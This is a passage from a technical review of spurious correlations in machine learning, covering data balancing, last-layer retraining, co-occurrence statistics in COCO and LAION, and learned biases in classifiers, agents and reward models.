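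Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise fewer samples. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training samples are bias-conflicting. The bias cue is easy to read, but the task cue is noisy and misleads the model on 20% of samples. A model that uses the bias cue has to memorise the 300 conflicting samples, while one that uses the task cue has to memorise 600. In the linear case the paper analyses, memorising more samples requires larger parameters, and training approaches the smallest parameters that fit the data with a given margin. Training therefore favours the bias cue, and up-weighting doesn't help because it doesn't change the number of samples to memorise.

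Discarding data does change how many samples a model has to memorise. If 300 bias-aligned and 300 bias-conflicting samples remain, a model that uses the bias cue still has to memorise 300 of them, but one that uses the task cue now has to memorise only 120.

In the paper's simulations, larger models did worse only when the bias-aligned groups were much larger than the others and the bias cue was clear enough relative to the task cue. When the groups were equal, larger models did better. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, likewise found that size usually helped pretrained networks if the classes were suitably balanced. Among networks that fit all their training data, it raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points. Without such balancing, larger networks did no better or did worse.

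### Discarding data from the large groups

Cutting every CelebA group to the size of the smallest keeps only 3.4% of the training images. In the 2020 experiments, a large network trained on those images still had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best weighted network trained on the full set. Average accuracy was about 89% for both.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason why this works. When extreme values are fairly common, groups of different sizes also differ in shape, which skews the maximum-margin boundary. Making the groups equal in size restores the symmetry.

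*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared discarding samples with other methods on four data sets. One was CivilComments, where the label is whether an online comment is toxic and the bias cue is whether it mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
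|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Drawing groups equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding to equal groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Discarding samples matched the other methods except on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there, because negation words help with only a small share of the sentence pairs.

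The main advantage of discarding is that it needs less regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for equal drawing and 10.3 for Group DRO, but by only 1.5 for discarding. Discarding was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for equal drawing. When training is short, the two methods are more alike than they seem, because equal drawing also leaves out many images from the large groups. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that three epochs of equal drawing on CelebA use only 44% of those images.

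### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines features from earlier layers into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network trained in the ordinary way fails to learn the task cue, or learns it but gives it too little influence in this layer. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, even though the background usually determined its predictions.

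Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without weights or bias labels.
2. Take a small set of samples with bias labels, preferably ones the network has not trained on, and discard some until all groups are equal in size.
3. Throw away the last layer and train a new one on this set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

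The last step is a logistic regression, so it takes little compute. In the main experiments, it was repeated on ten random balanced sets and the results were averaged. Only the validation set needed bias labels.

| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DFR | Average, ordinary training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
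| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that using samples the network had not trained on worked much better than reusing training data. This is probably because the network has memorised the rare training samples, so their features look easier to classify than those of new samples.

Average accuracy should fall somewhat, because these averages use the training set's group proportions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that relying on a bias cue can lower test error when the test data has the same proportions as the training data.

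DFR cannot recover a cue that the earlier layers have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two pictures, with a simple digit as the bias cue and a photograph of a car or truck as the task cue. When the digit always matched the label, retraining the last layer did not recover the task cue well, but it did when the second picture was a digit or an item of clothing. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes drop important features towards the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

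DFR also reduces some biases less than full retraining does. When shape and texture point to different labels, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, chooses the shape label 21% of the time. Training a new last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81%. Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76% to 65% with DFR and to 60% with full retraining.

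### When balancing makes things worse

Without bias labels, developers can still balance the classes, because they know every sample's class label. LaBonte and colleagues tested three ways to do this: up-weighting the smaller class, drawing from it more often, and discarding samples from the larger one. They trained their models for a long time without early stopping.

On CelebA and CivilComments, the first two methods improved worst-group accuracy early in training, but it then collapsed to about the same level as without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. CelebA's blond class contains few men, so the network trains on the same few blond men repeatedly. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

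Whether discarding data helps depends on which class the rare groups belong to. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so discarding dark-haired people keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the 184 images of landbirds on water belong to the larger class. Discarding landbirds until there are as many as waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184, and worst-group accuracy falls.

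LaBonte and colleagues also tested a compromise. They discarded part of the larger class, for example until it was twice the size of the smaller one, and then drew from both classes equally often. This worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments, while plain discarding remained best on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the compromise gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for equal drawing alone.

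### How far to trust the benchmark gains

Researchers still test newer methods on the same data sets. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute the average feature vector of each group. They then penalise the classifier for relying on differences between groups that share a label but not a bias-cue value. Their method's worst-group accuracy is 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. DFR had already reached 92.9% on Waterbirds in 2022, but comparing figures from different papers is risky because even the same method gets very different results from one paper to another. The networks in the table below all have the same architecture.

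| Source | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 89.0% |

Group DRO's reported advantage on Waterbirds is 28, 2 or 10 points, depending on the source. Much of this variation comes from differences in the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for every method, including ordinary training, and kept the setting and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with bias labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across the four data sets for ordinary training, and by 10.4 points for discarding samples to make the groups equal in size. Some of the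 gains that papers attribute to a training method may therefore come from tuning with bias labels. Idrissi and colleagues also ask whether these benchmarks represent a real problem, given how well simple balancing does on them.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another. They concluded that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance, and advised developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

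Salaudeen and colleagues, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), study related benchmarks that test models on data from new settings. They argue that many of these do not change the correlation between the bias cue and the label enough to penalise models that rely on the cue. One warning sign is a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new data. A test that penalised reliance on the cue should not show this pattern, but they found it in most of the leading benchmarks.

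## Co-occurrence counts as a substitute for bias labels

When every photograph in a data set has labels for many objects, the labels of some objects can serve as bias labels for others. For example, the labels of a photograph of skis already record whether it shows a person, so nobody needs to annotate people separately. For COCO, Mucsányi and colleagues suggest counting how often each pair of objects appears together, then giving a large weight to images that are unlikely according to the counts, such as a skateboard without a person. They warn that the counts are usually "only coarse proxies". The counts also miss any object that was not labelled.

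### From pair counts to unusual images

The calculation starts from a table A with one row for each image and one column for each category. An entry is 1 if the image contains an object of that category and 0 if it doesn't. The product AᵀA is the count matrix N, where N_ij is the number of images that contain both i and j, and the diagonal entry N_ii is the number that contain i. COCO's 80 object categories make 3,160 pairs, which an ordinary processor can count easily.

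Raw counts mostly show which objects are common. Two ratios are more useful, where N is the number of images:

$$\text{conditional frequency}=\frac{N_{ij}}{N_{ii}},\qquad \text{ratio to chance}=\frac{N\,N_{ij}}{N_{ii}\,N_{jj}}$$

The conditional frequency is the share of images containing object i that also contain object j. It depends on which object is i, since nearly every picture of skis shows a person but few pictures of people show skis. The ratio to chance divides the number of images containing both objects by the number expected if the two were independent, so it is the same in both directions.

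Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use a rescaled version of the second ratio, *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\left[p(i,j)/\big(p(i)\,p(j)\big)\right]}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here p is a share of all images. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is zero when the objects occur independently. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) also found this measure useful for data sets with very many labels.

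The measures can rank pairs differently, as in this imaginary set of 10,000 photographs.

| Pair | Images of the first | Images of the second | Both | Conditional frequency | Ratio to chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis, person | 100 | 5,000 | 95 | 95% | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Toaster, microwave | 20 | 150 | 9 | 45% | 30 | 0.48 |

Half of these photographs show a person, so the ratio to chance for any pair with "person" cannot exceed 2. The conditional frequency is better for finding objects that rarely appear without a certain other object, while the ratio to chance is better for finding pairs that are unusual given how common each object is.

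Gairola and colleagues computed the normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) for every pair of objects in 117,266 COCO training images. Toasters and microwaves score high, toasters and cars score low, and toasters and giraffes never appear together. For each object, the top 20% of its partners by NPMI count as typical and the bottom 20% as atypical. An image goes into the atypical test set if it shows the object with at least one atypical partner and no typical one. Models from five families scored 5 to 11 points lower on these images than on the typical ones.

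The ratios are unreliable when counts are small, because one odd photograph can make a rare pair look strongly associated. Gairola and colleagues therefore require at least five shared images before treating a partner as typical. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) also discarded pairs below a minimum count, although it had the opposite aim of using context to help recognition.

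The same matrix can set how often a rare combination occurs in training. Gairola and colleagues paste cut-out objects into training images and choose each pasted object j according to the largest object a already in the picture, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{3.5\,A(a,j)},\qquad A(a,j)=\frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

An object with an NPMI of −0.3 is then about four times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.5. If a pair never occurs together, A is 1, and the object is about 14 times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.5. Unlike weighting, pasting can thus add combinations that are missing from the data.

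The gain on real photographs was modest. With the sampling rule, one object detector's precision on atypical images was 45.5%, compared with 44.2% for the same pasting method without it, and the gap to typical images narrowed from 9.0 to 8.5 points. The training also included some generated pictures of unusual scenes and a final averaging of two models, so the rule may not account for the whole gain.

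### Choosing the pairs in COCO-Stuff

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) define an atypical image differently, as one that shows an object without its usual *context*. The context, which can be another object or a background, is the bias cue. They used COCO-Stuff, which adds labels for 91 kinds of background, such as road and grass, to COCO's 80 objects. Their classifier gives each of the 171 categories its own probability, so it can recognise several in one image.

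Their main example is skis. Of the 2,209 training images that contain skis, 2,180 (98.7%) also contain a person and 29 do not. The paper gives 2,209 as the number with a person. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, found the lower count when they rebuilt the experiments from scratch, and Singh and colleagues confirmed that 2,209 is the total.

Singh and colleagues chose the pairs of object and context as follows:

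1. For each object b, list every category z that appears in at least 20% of b's images.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on 80% of the training images.
3. On the remaining 20%, compute a bias score for b with each z on its list.
4. Take the z with the highest score as the context of b.
5. Keep the 20 objects with the highest scores.

The bias score is

$$\mathrm{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{mean probability of } b \text{ in images with both } b \text{ and } z}{\text{mean probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

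If a classifier gives skis an average probability of 0.80 in images with a person and 0.35 in images without one, the score is 2.3, close to the 2.28 in the paper. The score measures how much the classifier relies on people to recognize skis, not the reverse.

The counts are used only in the first step, to make a shortlist, and every later step needs a trained model. The next table gives the training counts for eight of the 20 pairs and their scores from the original model and the one Kim and colleagues trained.

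| Object, context | With context | Without | Conditional frequency | Score, Singh and colleagues | Score, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plant, vase | 930 | 2,152 | 30% | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Hair drier, towel | 54 | 74 | 42% | 4.00 | 3.49 |
| Cup, dining table | 3,186 | 3,140 | 50% | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Handbag, person | 4,380 | 411 | 91% | 1.81 | 2.25 |
| Skateboard, person | 2,473 | 38 | 98% | 7.36 | 3.41 |
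| Skis, person | 2,180 | 29 | 99% | 2.28 | 2.21 |
| Tennis racket, person | 2,336 | 24 | 99% | 4.15 | 1.26 |
| Baseball glove, person | 1,834 | 19 | 99% | 339.15 | 31.32 |

Co-occurrence counts alone would have produced a different list. Five of the 20 objects, including the hair drier and the potted plant, appear without their context more often than with it. In the second model, the hair drier scores much higher than the tennis racket, even though almost every racket appears with a person.

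The scores can be unstable. Only 19 training images show a baseball glove without a person, so the held-out fifth would contain about four of them. If the model gives those images probabilities near zero, the denominator is tiny and the score becomes very large. A high score also doesn't prove that the model relies on the context, because the images without it may be harder for other reasons. Singh and colleagues note, for example, that skateboards without people appear from more varied viewpoints.

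### The weights and their results

For each pair, Singh and colleagues weight the images that show the object without its context by

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of images with the context}}{\text{number of images without it}}}$$

All other images have a weight of one. For skis, α is the square root of 2,180/29, or about 8.7. A weight of 75 would make ski images with and without a person count equally in total. With 8.7, the 29 images without a person make up about 10% of the total weight of ski images, up from 1.3%.

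They also set a minimum weight of 3 on COCO-Stuff. Kim and colleagues found that the formula gave a lower weight for 13 of the 20 pairs, so the counts determined the weight for only the other seven, all of which have a person as the context.

The paper uses these weights in a method called *feature splitting*. The network's last layer receives 2,048 numbers that describe the image, and the method divides them into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the connections from the first half. The first half therefore has to learn what skis look like without the usual context. All other images train both halves, and the finished classifier uses both.

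Singh and colleagues compared this with several simpler methods. One multiplies the loss for an object by ten whenever the object appears without its context, regardless of the counts. Another removes every training image in which an object appears with its context.

They measured *mean average precision* (mAP). For each object, they rank the test images by the predicted probability that the object is present. Average precision is 100% if all the images with the object rank above all those without it, and mAP is the mean over the 20 objects. One test includes only those images of the object that lack its context, and the other only those that have it. Both tests also include all the images that don't contain the object.

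In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) later ran the same comparison with the same 20 pairs. Each cell gives the mAP without the context, then the mAP with it.

| Method | Singh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.5 / 66.2 | 23.9 / 65.0 | 24.1 / 64.8 |
| Ten-fold weight | 30.4 / 60.8 | 28.5 / 60.0 | 28.2 / 59.9 |
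| Removing images with the context | 28.4 / 28.7 | 29.0 / 59.6 | 28.1 / 60.1 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 / 66.0 | 28.1 / 64.8 | 26.8 / 64.1 |

The ten-fold weight raised recognition without the context by four to six points and lowered recognition with it by about five. Feature splitting raised recognition without the context slightly less, but lowered recognition with it by less than one point. The original result for removing images is an outlier, since both later attempts found a much smaller loss. Those two attempts share a university and an author, so they are not fully independent.

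The gap between the two tests can reflect the number of images to find as well as bias, because average precision tends to be lower when there are fewer of them. For skis, one test has 9 images to find among 39,520, and the other has 984 among 40,495. The comparison is fairer for cups, which appear in 1,514 test images without a dining table and 1,449 with one. Ordinary training still scored only 33.0% on cups without a table, compared with 68.1% on cups with one.

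Kim and colleagues also tested the two parts of feature splitting separately and found that only the combination helped. Without the context, mAP was 23.9% for ordinary training, 24.0% with the count-based weights alone, and 23.6% with splitting alone. The ten-fold weight may have worked better than the count-based weights because the count-based rule gave 13 of the objects a weight of only 3. The averages don't show whether weighting alone improved results for skis and gloves, which had weights close to ten under both rules.

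Much of the gain from feature splitting comes from very few photographs. In the original results, mAP on images without a person rose from 2.8% to 27.0% for skis, from 14.8% to 34.4% for skateboards and from 12.3% to 34.0% for baseball gloves. These three objects account for about three-quarters of the average improvement, but the test set has only 42 images of them without a person. Precision fell for seven of the 20 objects. Liang and colleagues separately evaluated the 14 biased objects that had at least 30 test images. On these, feature splitting scored lower than ordinary training, by 0.3 points on images without the context and 0.7 points on images with it.

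How much up-weighting lowers the mAP with the context also varies between data sets. On PASCAL, a smaller collection of everyday scenes, Liang and colleagues found that the ten-fold weight lowered it by only 0.4 points and raised the mAP without the context from 57.6% to 63.0%. On COCO-Stuff, they avoided the trade-off by adding 96,000 generated images of objects without their usual context, which raised the mAP to 29.5% without the context and 66.4% with it.

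Their results also show that a lower bias score need not mean a better model, because the score is a ratio and can fall when recognition with the context gets worse. Feature splitting lowered the score for potted plants from 1.59 to 1.25, but while recognition without the context improved by 2.0 points, recognition with it fell by 4.8. Feature splitting improved the score for eight of the 14 objects and the generated images for only three, although the generated images improved precision more in both tests.

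### Reusing a published list of biases

Kim and colleagues repeated the selection of pairs with their own ordinary classifier. On COCO-Stuff, 2 of the 20 biased categories changed: forks and computer mice replaced microwaves and tennis rackets. On DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs with labels such as "striped" and "denim", 10 of the 20 changed. Kim and colleagues expected some variation because the score depends on one particular model's predictions. They also note that the DeepFashion pairs have fewer images, which would make the scores noisier.

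The original and second lists for COCO-Stuff share 18 objects, but five of these have different contexts, so only 13 of the 20 pairs match. The second list pairs skis with snow, which scored 2.22, compared with 2.21 for person. Potted plants are paired with a vase in the original list, furniture in the second and a wall in the list by Liang and colleagues. All three may partly stand for the same cue, an indoor scene.

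Such differences change which images get extra weight. A photograph of a person carrying skis across a car park breaks the correlation between skis and snow, but not the one between skis and people. A developer who used the second list would up-weight it, while one who used the first would not.

A borrowed list can also make a model look less biased than it is. Kim and colleagues' ordinary classifier had an mAP without the context of 23.9% on the original pairs but 20.6% on its own pairs. Part of that difference may be because the two lists contain different objects, some of which are harder to recognise than others. Kim and colleagues still used the original pairs in their later experiments to keep their results comparable.

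A fixed list is useful for comparing methods on the same test. For choosing weights, it is safer to recompute the scores for the model in question, using labelled images it has not trained on. This takes little time once the model is trained. Kim and colleagues ran a classifier on all 40,504 test images in 5.6 minutes on one graphics processor.

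## How well co-occurrence counts predict the bias a model learns

A developer can compute co-occurrence counts before training, and so could use them to choose weights without first training a biased model. This works only if the cues that often appear with a label are also the ones the model learns to rely on. In experiments, the counts predict some biases fairly well but fail to predict others.

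### Gender bias and LAION-400M

The best evidence that co-occurrence counts predict learned bias comes from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in these images and compared the counts with the gender bias of CLIP models, which measure how well a text matches an image, and Stable Diffusion models, which generate images from text.

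The labelling had four steps:

1. An object detector drew boxes around the people in 376 million images. The team dropped all boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 200 million.
2. Three multimodal language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear.
3. The team trained a separate classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models. It matched the agreed label on 97% of held-out boxes and then labelled all 200 million.
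4. An image counted as female if it showed women and no men, and as male if it showed men and no women.

Two people checked 648 images by hand. The classifier did not confuse men with women in any of them, but it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was out of view.

The next step was to measure bias for more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appear in the captions at least 100 times. The data's bias for a word is the share of women among the male and female images with that word in the caption. For CLIP, the model's bias for a word c is

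$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F(c)-\bar{s}_M(c)}{\mathrm{sd}(c)}$$

where the first term is the word's average similarity to a set of images of women, the second is its average similarity to images of men, and sd(c) is the standard deviation over all these images. For Stable Diffusion, the bias is the share of women among 100 generated pictures of, say, a sailor.

A linear regression then predicted the model's bias for each word from the data's bias. Its R², the share of the variation between words that it accounts for, was 0.71 for a CLIP model on test images from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 on images from two other sources. It was 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Direct co-occurrences thus predict roughly 60–70% of the variation in gender bias.

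The errors for single words are still large. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is √0.36, or 60%, of the error from guessing the average bias for every word. The regression also needs the model's measured biases to set its slope and intercept, so before training, the counts could roughly rank the words but not predict the size of each bias.

Girrbach and colleagues could not settle whether counts predict racial bias, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The data do contain racial associations. For example, the classifier labelled people Middle Eastern about three times as often as usual in images with a crime-related word in the caption. The regression also does not account for indirect links, where a word often appears with a second word that in turn appears mostly with one gender. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only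 one to three points, so the assumption of a straight line is not the main reason the regression leaves variation unexplained. The team did not train a model on rebalanced data, so they did not test whether changing the counts changes the bias.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) also supports the use of counts. It reports a strong correlation between how often concepts appear together in CLIP's training data and CLIP's accuracy, although its experiments rely partly on generated images.

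### Word counts and language models

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, made a similar comparison for text. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one expression, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a sentence about people in Italy. For each pair, they calculated how much more strongly the group is associated with the stereotyped wording than with the alternative in the training text, measuring association as the logarithm of the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence. They then correlated this difference with the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

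The correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards in both models. One of them trained for 143,000 steps. In the model whose later training stages were published, the correlation lasted through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Changing the data gives stronger evidence than a correlation. The language model Tülu 3 often adds the phrase "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces the habit to the examples used in *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller data set). The model never produced the phrase when it was removed from all the examples. The proportion of examples containing the phrase also affected how often the model used it. Here the count describes the learned habit well, perhaps because the model is imitating the phrase and has no competing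 cue.

But models trained on data with the same counts can still learn different biases. Yahia and colleagues compared ten language models that differed only in their random seed. Their overall scores on one stereotype test varied by 3.9 percentage points, while their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. No statistic of the training data can predict these differences between the models, because they were all trained on the same data.

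### Equal correlations, unequal cues

A count also doesn't measure how easily a network learns a cue. In the diagonal sets of Scimeca and colleagues, the counts are the same for every cue, yet the networks preferred colour. One of the three, a 20-layer network, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the team stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the preferred cue.

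Each cue's complexity was estimated by finding the smallest network of one type that could learn to label the cue with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Place in the order of preference | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | More than 273,000 |

The order of preference matches the order of complexity and was stable over ten random starts, so in this case it predicts the learned bias where the counts cannot.

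Networks tended to learn to classify by colour even when training began close to a different solution. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that classified by shape, scale or orientation, changed their parameters by varying amounts and trained them again on the diagonal set. The larger the change, the more the retrained networks classified by colour. Networks that already classified by colour continued to do so even after large changes.

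On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy, which suggests that they also used an unlabelled cue. Co-occurrence counts would not include such a cue.

Language models also rely on some features more than others. When the small language model Qwen3-1.7B is fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose, it sorts new passages by language, putting Spanish prose with the Spanish code. In tests of 37 text features, a single strength score for each feature correctly predicted which of two perfectly correlated features the model would follow in 92% of held-out pairs. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

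When the prompt named the feature that the model was supposed to use, fine-tuning usually moved the model towards that feature, even though the passages and their counts stayed the same. Reversing a correlation could also change which feature the model learned. It learned mood when one class had confident, happy passages and the other had hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. Language models wrote the passages and AI tools did much of the experimental work, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

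### A threshold in the response

Even for a single cue, the bias need not grow in proportion to the correlation. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an *agent*, here a language model that can search the web or run Python code while it works on a question. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code, and rewarded it when its final answer was correct.

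The bias cue was an instruction to put the final answer between certain tags. At first, it appeared with every factual question and with none of the mathematics problems. The team then varied how strongly the instruction correlated with factual questions. To measure the learned bias, they gave the agent new mathematics problems with and without the instruction and compared how often the agent searched the web. The table gives the difference in search rate, in percentage points, for two sets of problems, the harder DeepMath and the easier GSM8K.

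| Share of cue samples that went with search | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

An agent trained without the cue had differences of 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the cue had close to no effect at 70% and below. A straight line through the six DeepMath results would predict about 6 extra points at 70%, where the measured difference was zero. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of only this cue and trained one agent at each strength, so the threshold could be different for another cue or another random seed. Accuracy on the coloured digits of Nam and colleagues fell steadily as the correlation grew stronger, so not every bias has a visible threshold.

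Even when the correlation was 100%, the effect depended heavily on the cue and the task. A marker that looked like a web index reference increased searching on GSM8K by 39.2 points. Markers that suggested Python code were attached to every mathematics problem in training, but they caused little or no extra use of Python on factual questions.

Yang and colleagues attribute this difference partly to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics. It may never have learned a reliable habit of using Python that the cue could trigger. The meaning of the cue seems to matter too. When the team attached the code markers to the factual questions, which the agent had learned to answer, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. A developer with only the co-occurrence counts would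 have expected the same bias in all these cases.

### Biases from earlier training

Many models start from a network already trained on a larger data set. Counting co-occurrences in the developer's own data can then completely miss a bias that comes from the earlier training. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows this with cats and dogs from COCO. They first trained a network on images where people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new images of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which showed a person.

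In the second data set, the co-occurrence count is zero for both "dog and person" and "cat and person". Yet the presence of people strongly affected the finished model's predictions, whether the team retrained only the last layer or the whole network.

A linear classifier shows why. For an input x with label y, coded as 0 or 1, a gradient step changes the parameters w by an amount proportional to

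$$\bigl(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y\bigr)\,x$$

where σ turns the score into a probability. Suppose one entry of x records whether a person is present. If it is zero in every new image, the corresponding entry of the update is zero too, and fine-tuning leaves the parameter for people exactly as it was. Deep networks are more complicated, but they too get no direct evidence about people from images that contain none.

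Balanced data don't always remove an inherited bias either. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell young faces from old ones on 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. They then retrained its last layer on faces with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The network still tended to classify men as old and women as young. Gender and age are independent in this second set, so any weighting rule based on its counts would give every group a weight of one.

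Counting the original data would help only in part. In another experiment, the team added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. The more photographs had the square, the more it affected the original network. After fine-tuning on other data sets, the square still affected predictions, but the size of the effect no longer depended on how many photographs had it. When the team added the square at random to the new training images, retraining the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

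The team planted or amplified the biases in these experiments, but inherited biases also occur naturally. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and networks trained on it associate round yellow shapes with that class. Even after these networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, pasting a yellow disc onto the pictures skewed their predictions. The disc did not have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

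### Preference data and preference models

Developers of AI assistants often train a *preference model* to predict which of two answers people would rather have. It is also called a reward model when its scores serve as the reward for training an assistant. Its training data are pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person chose. In these data, the equivalent of a co-occurrence count is how often the chosen answer has a certain feature when the other one lacks it.

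Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared such counts with the behaviour of four reward models trained on the same collection. They examined 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

To test the models, the team had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. A second rewrite removed the feature. The team compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of the rewriting wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the feature. Three people also judged each pair.

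| Feature | Chosen in the training data | Preferred by the reward models | Preferred by people in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| List format | 65.5% | 89.5% | About the same as the models |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Lists rank above jargon in both the data and the models' choices. However, the bias for jargon is slightly positive in the data and slightly negative in the models' choices. The models still chose jargon more than twice as often as people did in the test. They also chose the longer answer in 60.1% of cases, compared with 33.7% for people.

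Comparing the first two columns directly is risky because they describe different pairs. In the training data, an answer with jargon may also be longer or more accurate, while the test tries to hold everything else constant. Averaged over five features, including jargon, flattery and vagueness, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that models may turn small imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

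Training on additional pairs weakened these preferences, which supports the view that the data contribute to them. The team took rejected answers, rewrote them to include a feature such as jargon, and trained the models to prefer the original chosen answer. The models' preference for jargon fell by 26 points and their preference for vague answers by 30, with almost no change in overall quality on a standard test.

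Of the two features in the table, lists had the larger imbalance, so a developer going by the counts would have corrected them before jargon. But the models already agreed with people about lists. After the correction, the models disagreed with people about lists on 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%, although with about 100 pairs a change of this size could be chance.

### Using counts as a shortlist and a first guess

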